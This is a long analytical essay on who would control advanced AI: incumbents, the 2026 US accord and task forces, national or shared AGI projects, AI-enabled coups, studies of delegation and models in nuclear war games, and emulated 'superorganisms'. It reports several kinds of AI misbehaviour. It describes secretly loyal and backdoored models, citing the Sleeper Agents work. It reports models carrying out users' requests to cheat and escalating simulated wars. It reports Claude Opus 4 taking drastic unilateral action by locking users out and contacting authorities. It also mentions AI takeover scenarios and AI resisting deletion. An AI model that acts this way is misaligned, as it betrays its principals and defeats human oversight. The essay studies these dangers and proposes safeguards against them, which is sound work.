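Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied what happened to incumbents in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986). They followed the American airline, cement and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980, looking for rare breakthroughs that sharply improved cost or performance. They called a breakthrough "competence-enhancing" if it built on what existing firms knew how to do, and "competence-destroying" if it made that knowledge obsolete.

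New firms introduced most of the competence-destroying breakthroughs, and existing firms introduced most of the competence-enhancing ones. In the 1890s, for example, cement makers began to use rotary kilns that burned powdered coal, and their experience with the old vertical kilns helped them little in running these. But airlines that bought jets could still use what they knew about routes, schedules and maintenance. Competence-destroying breakthroughs made an industry more turbulent, while competence-enhancing ones made it more settled. Demand grew faster after both kinds, and experts' forecasts of it became less accurate. The firms that moved first grew faster than the others.

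Three industries with a few breakthroughs each are a small sample. The reasoning could also be circular, because researchers may decide that a breakthrough destroyed competence after seeing that the old firms lost.

By this standard, language models should have favoured Google. Eight of its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, in 2017, and the company had data, computers and DeepMind. But all eight had left by 2023. In AI, much of a firm's competence lies with a few hundred people who can resign, so a new company can hire them. Chatbots also threatened the way Google made money without making its engineers' knowledge obsolete, a case that Tushman and Anderson's two categories barely cover.

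Entrants also needed computing power, which they could not get by hiring people. David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why inventors often lose to firms that own "complementary assets", the factories, sales networks and services needed to exploit an invention. His best-known example is EMI, a British company that brought out the first CT scanner in the early 1970s but left the business within about eight years, after larger makers of medical equipment caught up. In AI, the scarce complementary asset has been computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic got it by giving Microsoft, Amazon and Google a share of their gains, so the incumbents did well even where entrants built better models.

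Six companies signed the AI accord that the White House published in September 2026. Google, Meta and Nvidia were founded in 2004 or earlier, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were less than eleven years old. New companies have taken two to seven years to become important, so if human-level AI arrives within five years, its first owners will probably be existing companies or ones that split off from them.

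This may change after human-level AI. In almost every industry except AI itself, established firms would lose the advantage of their expertise, because anyone could rent skills that had taken those firms decades to acquire. A new drug company or arms maker could then grow very quickly. Starting a new frontier AI developer would be harder, because the existing ones would have their own AI researchers and most of the chips. But their advantage in computing power depends on electricity, permits and physical protection, all of which governments control.

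### Public institutes that test models

Britain opened the first AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its researchers test companies' models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but no law requires companies to provide them. Its budget of about £66 million a year is large for such a body, but Anthropic's share listing raised roughly 900 times as much. The United States also announced a similar institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

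The European Union's AI Office is the exception. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers apply to models on the European market, so a developer that used its most capable system only inside its laboratories in California might avoid most of them.

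According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), a June 2026 order encouraged but did not require developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump and the heads of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.) Each company agreed to four layers of control:

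- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up these commitments as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them in full, including a remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it until Congress or a regulator codifies it.

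The outside audits are the most substantial part of the accord, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient. Financial auditing had a similar weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors, but the accord has no equivalent.

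On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he wants to borrow from how the commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

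Trump had said that he would model the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The two have little in common so far. Congress created the Space Force as a branch of the military with its own budget and thousands of personnel, whereas the Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials who keep their other jobs. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it established itself for 120 days, ending in mid-February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and quotes Clayton as saying that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

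The task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It planned to work out how developers should warn the government about break-ins and other incidents. Its charter also proposes examining whether to make such warnings a legal duty. The Atomic Energy Commission had authority from Congress from the start, but Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the task force had no durable strategy backed by such authority.

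The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force by a memorandum of 13 October to coordinate criminal and civil cases. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that it took over the staff and open matters of an earlier AI task force from January. Because prosecutors already have legal powers, this body can do more than Clayton's without new legislation. But National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a mandate that mainly concerns foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, and protecting American technology from them. The task force would therefore do little to deter a developer that takes large risks while obeying the law.

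| Body or agreement | Legal powers | Staff and money | Position late in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own; tests by agreement | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | In operation |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None of its own; tests by agreement | Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 | In operation |
| EU AI Office | Information requests, recalls and fines, through the Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Able to use these powers since August |
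| White House accord | None | The companies' own teams and auditors | First deadlines set in December |
| Super Intelligence Force | Only those its members' agencies already have | Four leaders with other posts; budget not public | Due to report to Trump early in 2027 |
| Justice Department task force | The department's existing powers to prosecute and sue | Staff of the earlier task force; budget not public | Announced on 5 November |
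| US-China dialogue | None | Officials of both governments | Discussed by Trump and Xi in November |

On 3 December the leaders of Clayton's force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies were to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. If they do, the accord will have produced a checkable result about three months after it was signed. Congress may also take more interest. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Democratic majorities elected in November will probably investigate the companies.

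The first stated purpose of Clayton's force is to keep America ahead in AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He has rejected calls for a pause because other countries would continue developing AI. Parliament's control over the East India Company did not make the company's neighbours safer, and a state that took charge of AI mainly to beat other countries might accept more risk than the companies do.

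### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, starting by November. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Before Trump travelled to China that month, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

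After the November meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is much broader but vaguer, because "taking part" could mean giving an officer a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

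The dialogue could still help with one of the dangers in the nuclear case, that a country acts on a false belief about its rival. A channel for incidents would let one side explain that an escaped AI agent was an accident, not an attack. It would not let either side check how close the other is to human-level AI. Trump said on the same trip that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so an agreement with inspectors looked unlikely for now.

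### Who would end up in control

Forecasts of who would control the most powerful AI depend largely on how fast people expect it to improve. Christiano, who expected the technology to spread, thought power would stay with several parties. People who expect a sudden jump more often predict that a government will take charge. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the American government to have its own project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies working for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has one ending in which AI systems take over and kill almost everybody, and another in which a small committee of officials and company executives controls an obedient superintelligence.

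Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the fullest argument that the first project to build human-level AI (which it calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI) could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If the developers can make the AI do what they intend, they must decide whose instructions it follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AI then improves itself rapidly to superintelligence, the board gains a decisive strategic advantage. It could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or sabotage competing projects. It would give up power only if it chose to.

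Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to reach that position. The company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to. A government-run project faces no such authority at home, but other countries could demand a copy of the AI by threatening war or refusing to supply essential parts for making chips. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Such threats may not be very credible from countries that rely on the leader for their defence. Cutting off supplies would also take effect slowly, since chips that the leader has already installed would keep working.

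The claim about companies is persuasive when it comes to force. No company has an army, and the American government has shown that it will use its power over companies. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. To get those limits removed, the Pentagon threatened to invoke a law that lets the government direct private production. It then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

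Forethought is probably right that no company could outgrow a hostile and well-informed American government, but it is much less certain that officials would notice the danger in time and want to act. In October 2026 Clayton's force was still working out how companies should tell the government about a break-in, so it might not hear of one, or of a sudden gain in capability. A company could also keep its government friendly by being useful, as the East India Company did with its payments to the Treasury, and a chief executive who shared control with a president would not need to defeat the state.

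If a government did take control, it would probably put a new organisation in charge. None of the American bodies of 2026 could run a frontier developer, and Clayton's has no research laboratory. Forethought expects that a government that intervened late would set up its project hastily and without other countries, so it wants people to plan one beforehand.

### A single national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters argue that a single project could protect its secrets better than several companies can. They say it would also end the race between American developers, and could spend longer on safety if it had a comfortable lead over China.

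The American government already has a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, but it uses AI for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology and does not bring the frontier developers under public control. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) instructed the energy secretary to list at least 20 scientific problems within 60 days and to seek to demonstrate a first working platform for one of them within 270 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) compared the programme's scale to that of the Manhattan Project.

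If a country had a single national AI project, hardly anyone there could resist whoever ran it. Today, a researcher who objects to one company's plans can join another, and several companies can refuse a government that dislikes one company's conditions. Merging the companies would remove both of these checks. Elections and courts would still exist, but they take months or years to act and have little power over a secret programme. Forethought prefers public to private control because a company's AI might simply obey its chief executive, but it wants several governments involved because it worries that a single one could become authoritarian.

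Another objection is that an American project might provoke the attack that its lead was supposed to prevent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would probably sabotage an American project rather than wait for it to succeed, just as America would sabotage a Chinese one.

### A project shared by several countries

Forethought, which calls its recommendations weakly held, proposes that a coalition of democracies run the project, so that the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. The coalition could include every country that matters to the chip supply. The first agreement would be explicitly temporary, because people would design a better permanent one with more time to think and AI's help. Countries outside the coalition would get large economic benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

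Each country's vote would have a fixed weight. With one vote for each country, a member with 3.4 million people would have 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote for each person, a country could seize control by increasing its population, which it might do very fast if digital minds counted as citizens. Fixed weights prevent this, but Forethought acknowledges that they may become badly out of proportion as real populations change.

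Forethought's case for leaving out most of the world is weaker. It considers going from one ruler to 100 million represented people far more important than going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion, because the first step is a gain of eight orders of magnitude and the second adds only about one more. But by the same arithmetic, going from one ruler to a committee of ten would matter about as much as including the rest of the world, and few of the people left out would agree with that. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. That difference is real, but 31% is still high for a coalition of democracies.

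The model for the temporary agreement is Intelsat, a body that 11 countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but a permanent agreement reduced its power in 1973. America accepted less control partly because a global telephone network is worth little without other countries to call.

The comparison fails because a leader with superintelligence might need nothing from its partners by the time the temporary agreement ran out, and they would then have no way to make it renegotiate. This is the hardest problem for a shared project. As with the Baruch Plan, the partners would have to rely on a promise that the leader would have to keep when it was strongest. They could reduce the risk by placing the project's computers in several countries and requiring approval from more than one government before anyone changed the AI's instructions.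 The leading country would have to accept those terms before the project succeeded, while it still needed the others' chips, money or consent.

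## Replacing staff who can refuse: AI-enabled coups and experiments on delegation

Rules about who may change an AI's instructions matter within a single country or company as well as between governments. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out the plan, and any of them can refuse, resign or warn others. Refusal by staff is one of the seven restraints listed at the start, and human-level AI could remove it by doing their work.

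### How much refusal has mattered

On 13 March 1920 a brigade of right-wing volunteers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. Kapp had enough soldiers to hold the capital but not enough people to run a state, and he gave up after four days. Senior civil servants had ignored his orders, the central bank had refused him money, and workers had begun a general strike that stopped Berlin's trains and cut off its electricity.

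In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers, hoping to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Some elite paratroopers followed them, but most of the French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts. De Gaulle broadcast a speech forbidding soldiers to obey the generals, and conscripts heard it on their transistor radios. Many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within a week.

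These two failures show only that refusal is sometimes enough to stop a coup. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Subordinates therefore often go along with a coup or wait to see who is winning. Refusal can also help the plotters. As Kapp's brigade approached Berlin, the defence minister wanted the army to stop it, but most of the generals he consulted would not fire on fellow soldiers.

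Replacing people with AI could weaken this restraint even if the AI were no more obedient than they were. Suppose a plot fails if any one of ten people refuses to take part, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If copies of one AI model do all ten jobs, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance is close to 80%. A plotter who controls a copy of the model could also rehearse by asking it to join the coup a thousand times, in different words, and wiping its memory after each refusal, which he couldn't do with a colonel.

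### Three ways to do without people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, gives the fullest account of this danger and describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. Davidson also discussed it in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI.

The simplest way is for a leader to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A head of state could do this gradually, and could justify it by saying that rival countries are automating their armed forces and that soldiers are supposed to obey the chain of command anyway. Nobody would have to agree to a coup at any stage, and by the time he gave an illegal order, most of those receiving it would be AI systems.

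Human-level AI would make some kinds of staff replaceable sooner than others. It could quickly supply the administrators, accountants and engineers whom Kapp lacked. Supplying the Algiers generals with reliable infantry would take longer, because it would require large numbers of robots or armed drones. Until those exist, a leader would still need people to hold streets and buildings, though AI could help him watch them and identify the ones likely to disobey.

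A less visible method is to give AI systems a secret loyalty. Such a system behaves normally and passes its tests but serves someone other than its apparent owner. A developer's chief executive might have it trained this way, or a few engineers or a foreign intelligence service might do so without the executive's knowledge. The armed forces might then buy and deploy the system. If AI systems also build their successors, a disloyal one could pass its loyalty on to many later models.

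Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is possible. They trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that can judge when to betray its owner and hide its purpose for years, and nobody has disclosed building the second kind.

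The last route is exclusive access. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading developer's internal systems might become far more capable than anything available to outsiders. The few people who controlled those systems could use them to design weapons, break into military networks, plan strategy or influence officials, and nobody else would have comparable systems to detect or counter a coup attempt. Today a chief executive needs hundreds of researchers to stay ahead, and they could object, but he would need them less if AI did the research.

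*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. The two dangers are connected because a leader who dismisses everyone who might refuse his orders also dismisses the people who could have checked whether the AI was obeying him. His life would then depend on the AI's loyalty, which might make a sensible plotter hesitate.

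The table sets the main safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors propose beside a difficulty with each.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff openly loyal to one leader | Rules that AI systems must refuse to help with a coup; armed forces that buy systems from several developers | The leader may be able to change the rules, especially in an emergency |
| Secret loyalties | Independent audits of models, their training data and the code used to train them; security that also binds senior executives | Auditors may not know which hidden behaviour to look for |
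| Exclusive access | Published information about what models can do and how developers use their computers; access for several independent groups | Wider access may also help criminals and foreign spies |

They also advise governments against merging AI development into one central project unless other dangers make it necessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

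These safeguards would be much easier to set up now than later. A board or legislature can insist on an outside audit while the company still depends on its staff, customers and regulators. A leader who already had an obedient automated army would be as hard to persuade to give it up as the East India Company's governors would have been to disband their regiments. He would also face less risk of mutiny than they did, because their soldiers could refuse orders.

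### What people ask machines to do

Researchers have tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them and whether machines obey orders that people refuse, though they cannot experiment on real coups. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which participants could earn more by lying. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

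In the first study, 597 Americans were divided into four groups. In one group, people reported the rolls themselves, and in the other three they gave instructions to a simple computer program. One of these three groups had to write an explicit rule, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Another chose one of three sets of examples to train the program, and the third set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 participants, let people in the three program groups choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The results for those who used it were nearly the same as in the first study.

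| How participants reported or gave instructions | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. A participant who turned the dial towards profit never had to write "report a six when you see a two". A president could do something similar by telling an AI system to keep order during an election, leaving it to work out whom to arrest. A human official would probably ask what he meant, and he would have to say it aloud or back down.

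Köbis and colleagues then compared human helpers with language models. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English and recruited 975 others to carry them out. Both kinds of helper nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. When the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of the time. Many of the human helpers refused and reported the rolls honestly, although they earned more if they followed their instructions.

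The gap was smaller in a task modelled on tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Machines carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

The people writing instructions for the dice game did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In the tax task, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted human helpers to declare. The larger danger in these results therefore comes from the machines' obedience and from forms of instruction that people cannot easily use on each other, such as the dial.

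The researchers tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that false reporting is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each one either in the operator's background instructions to the model or at the end of the participant's message. In the dice game, GPT-4 usually became honest after any of these warnings, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the message. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a model with good general principles will apply them to each new order. Relying on explicit bans is also impractical, since somebody would have to foresee every crime and forbid it.

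These results are a weak guide to how AI would respond to an order to help with a coup. At most 25 cents depended on cheating in the dice game, and a model may treat a small lie in a game very differently from an order to arrest judges. The models obeyed less often in the tax task, which fits this possibility. They also date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models.

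The human helpers may be unrepresentative too, because they were strangers on the internet who could refuse with almost no consequences. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, a man in a laboratory coat told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and in the best-known version 26 out of 40 went to the maximum. Soldiers under military discipline have even more reason to obey. So the difference between human and machine obedience might be much smaller in an army than in an online survey.

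Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which members of a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Groups succeeded more often when members delegated their decisions to artificial agents. A likely reason is that delegation commits people in advance, so they can't stop contributing in anger when others give little. Whether delegation does harm seems to depend on what the task rewards, since a participant in the dice game gained by cheating, while everyone in the group game could lose if too few cooperated.

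### Language models in nuclear war games

War games test decisions closer to the ones that matter. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and it disclosed the accident only to the model whose action it had replaced.

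At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of nuclear moves, so threats did little good. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents generated by the program made its already extreme moves worse.

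GPT-5.2 escalated much more when games had a deadline. Without one, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. Even then, it tried to limit its attacks to military targets and never deliberately chose the last step. Its training seems to have discouraged escalation without preventing it.

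Human-level AI might shorten the time available for real decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines history since 1925 running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet officer, would have less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the crisis, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Before refusing an order, a subordinate needs time to understand it, doubt it and find others who share the doubt. Faster events would weaken that restraint even where people kept their jobs, and Payne's results give no reason to expect AI replacements to become more careful when hurried.

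Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

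But these simulations cannot show what the models would do if they controlled real weapons. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. The games had winners, some models were told that their opportunity might not come again, and the model playing one of the leaders was told that he was unpredictable. Using nuclear weapons in a board game doesn't reveal a wish to use real ones, and a model trained on thousands of stories about war may be continuing a war story. No people played Payne's game, so we don't know how often humans with the same instructions would have used nuclear weapons. Payne also can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other differences between scenarios.

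The models also played leaders, not the subordinates whose restraint matters here. A model that orders a nuclear strike as president might still refuse as the officer receiving the order, and Payne did not test this. His games are better evidence against the narrower hope that AI systems will absorb the nuclear taboo from human writing and apply it without further training. Payne adds that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how it would have held in a worse crisis.

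### Building AI staff that refuse

AI staff could instead be harder to corrupt than people. An AI official has no pension to lose and no family for a dictator to threaten. Copies of the same model would also tend to behave alike, which makes an obedient AI workforce dangerous but would make a law-abiding one very difficult to subvert. If one copy reliably refused an illegal order, the others probably would too, so a plotter could not simply replace it with a more willing colleague.

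Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues developed this idea in the Fordham Law Review article *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the person they work for. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, the proposal follows the existing law on human agents. An employee who commits a crime on his employer's orders is still responsible for it, and the law was written on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey it. If a company or government replaces these people with machines that have no such duty, it can break the law with less risk that anyone involved will object.

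Existing law does not always fit AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on what a person intended, a test that is hard to apply to a machine. Some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when a very fast system does them millions of times. For example, a set of AI agents might distort a financial market without any of them committing an offence that legislators had foreseen.

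A more serious problem is that a leader may control the law. He could declare an emergency, appoint friendly judges or have his lawyers approve an order. An AI system that followed official interpretations of the law would then obey him. If it relied on its own interpretation, it might block a lawful government by mistake. The German generals of 1920 also relied on their own view of what the army should do. A partial solution is to have the system refuse a short list of acts, such as arresting legislators or cancelling an election, until several independent institutions confirm that the act is lawful.

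Developers may not build such systems unless somebody requires them to. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that events have disproved an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until there was a credible way to make them safe. A company choosing an AI assistant may see little benefit in one that could refuse its orders. In another of their experiments, Köbis and colleagues let people choose a helper after seeing how each one had reported earlier rolls, and people preferred dishonest helpers.

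Some developers have nevertheless tried. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how they should behave. In it, the company notes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed help from many others, and asks Claude to refuse to be one of those "many hands", even if the request comes from Anthropic. Davidson and his co-authors recommend almost exactly this rule. But the constitution describes what the company is aiming for, and a model may not behave as its developer intends.

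Some evidence suggests that trained models can do more than refuse. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on tests in which it gave Claude Opus 4 evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to their computer and an instruction to take initiative. The model often locked the users out or emailed journalists and the police. Both a plotter and an innocent company would have good reason to fear such an assistant, because a model that sees only part of the evidence can accuse the wrong people, as Anthropic warned.

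Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that training can make models refuse some harmful orders, but not that they would keep refusing if a determined owner tried to change them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's games until a deadline approached, and the models in the dice game cheated despite general warnings. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, which usually costs very little compared with building the model. Developers also keep versions with fewer safeguards for testing. A chief executive planning a coup would use one of those, so the public model's refusals would not stop him.

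In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could keep its limits on military use because people at the company were willing to defend them and the government did not control it. If one official had controlled both the armed forces and the model's training, he could have changed the model without asking anyone.

AI could therefore strengthen or remove the restraint that staff provide, depending on whom or what the systems are built to obey. Nobody can decide what a whole human army will refuse to do, because that depends on hundreds of thousands of people with different upbringings and loyalties, but a team training AI systems could come close. If the systems obey whoever holds the top post, that person could carry out a coup alone. If they obey the law and require several institutions to approve any change to their instructions, a leader would face a workforce that refuses unlawful orders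 more consistently than any human one has. The leader would then concentrate on persuading, threatening or replacing the people who can retrain the systems, and there might be only a few dozen of them.

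## Organisations made of AI: copied minds, automated firms and groups of agents

A leader with an obedient AI workforce would still make the main decisions. An organisation could go further and give AI nearly every job, including management. It might then behave unlike any human organisation, mainly because it could copy its members. When a successful company opens a new branch today, it has to staff it with new people, who may need years to learn what the original staff know. If the staff were software, the company could duplicate a whole department as soon as it had enough computers to run the copies.

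### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) examines how copying minds might change an organisation's willingness to take risks. He assumes that scientists learn to build whole brain emulations, software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. Anyone with enough hardware could copy an emulation, and the copies would gradually diverge as they had different experiences. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that share aims and would each sacrifice themselves for the group.

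Most of these sacrifices would be routine. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored, so a company could save an emulation in its best state, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The company could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the most productive and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its own survival would want to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. Shulman compares its attitude to that of someone who wakes up with no memory of the night before.

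Deletion would also reduce the principal-agent problem. An employer could put copies of one emulation through any number of staged temptations, which is impossible with a human candidate, and could also inspect the software. If the copies passed, the employer would save that version and use only fresh copies of it, deleting each one before experience could change its loyalties. Shulman imagines billions of such copies forming a uniform army, bureaucracy and police force that could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents.

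He expects competition to favour these groups even if most people would refuse to join one. Employers would need only a few willing people, because they could copy each one without limit. Some people probably would be willing, since in a 2009 survey more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. As the number of copies grew, wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy, and superorganisms with even a modest advantage could then outbid everyone else for hardware. A country could ban superorganisms, but one that allowed them might outgrow it.

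Shulman illustrates the effect on risk with a war between two powers. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. An ordinary person on the attacking side would have a one-in-ten chance of living to see victory. If she values her present life at 1 and death at 0, then by the first section's calculation she should support the attack only if life after victory is worth more than 10. A superorganism that cares only about its eventual size should attack whenever it expects to end up larger than before. It can replace the dead from saved copies, so their loss is no worse than everyday deletion.

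Such a group would still have reasons for caution. The example assumes that the strike succeeds and that the winner can rebuild using the spoils of war, even though its attack has destroyed the enemy. A superorganism could also permanently lose all its hardware and saved copies. Rivals could therefore still deter it, but they would have to threaten its data centres and backups, because the expected deaths of its members, which might stop a human government, would matter much less.

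Shulman also thinks copying could help keep the peace. Rival governments could form joint inspection teams from copies that each side trusts, then reset the inspectors to an earlier state so that they took no secrets home. This would be a considerable advantage, because disputes about inspection helped to defeat the Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and today's AI systems are not copies of particular people. In a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general. Trained AI might even fit it better, since it would not necessarily inherit a human fear of death. (It might still learn one from human writing, or resist deletion because it had a task to finish.)

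### Clans of copies

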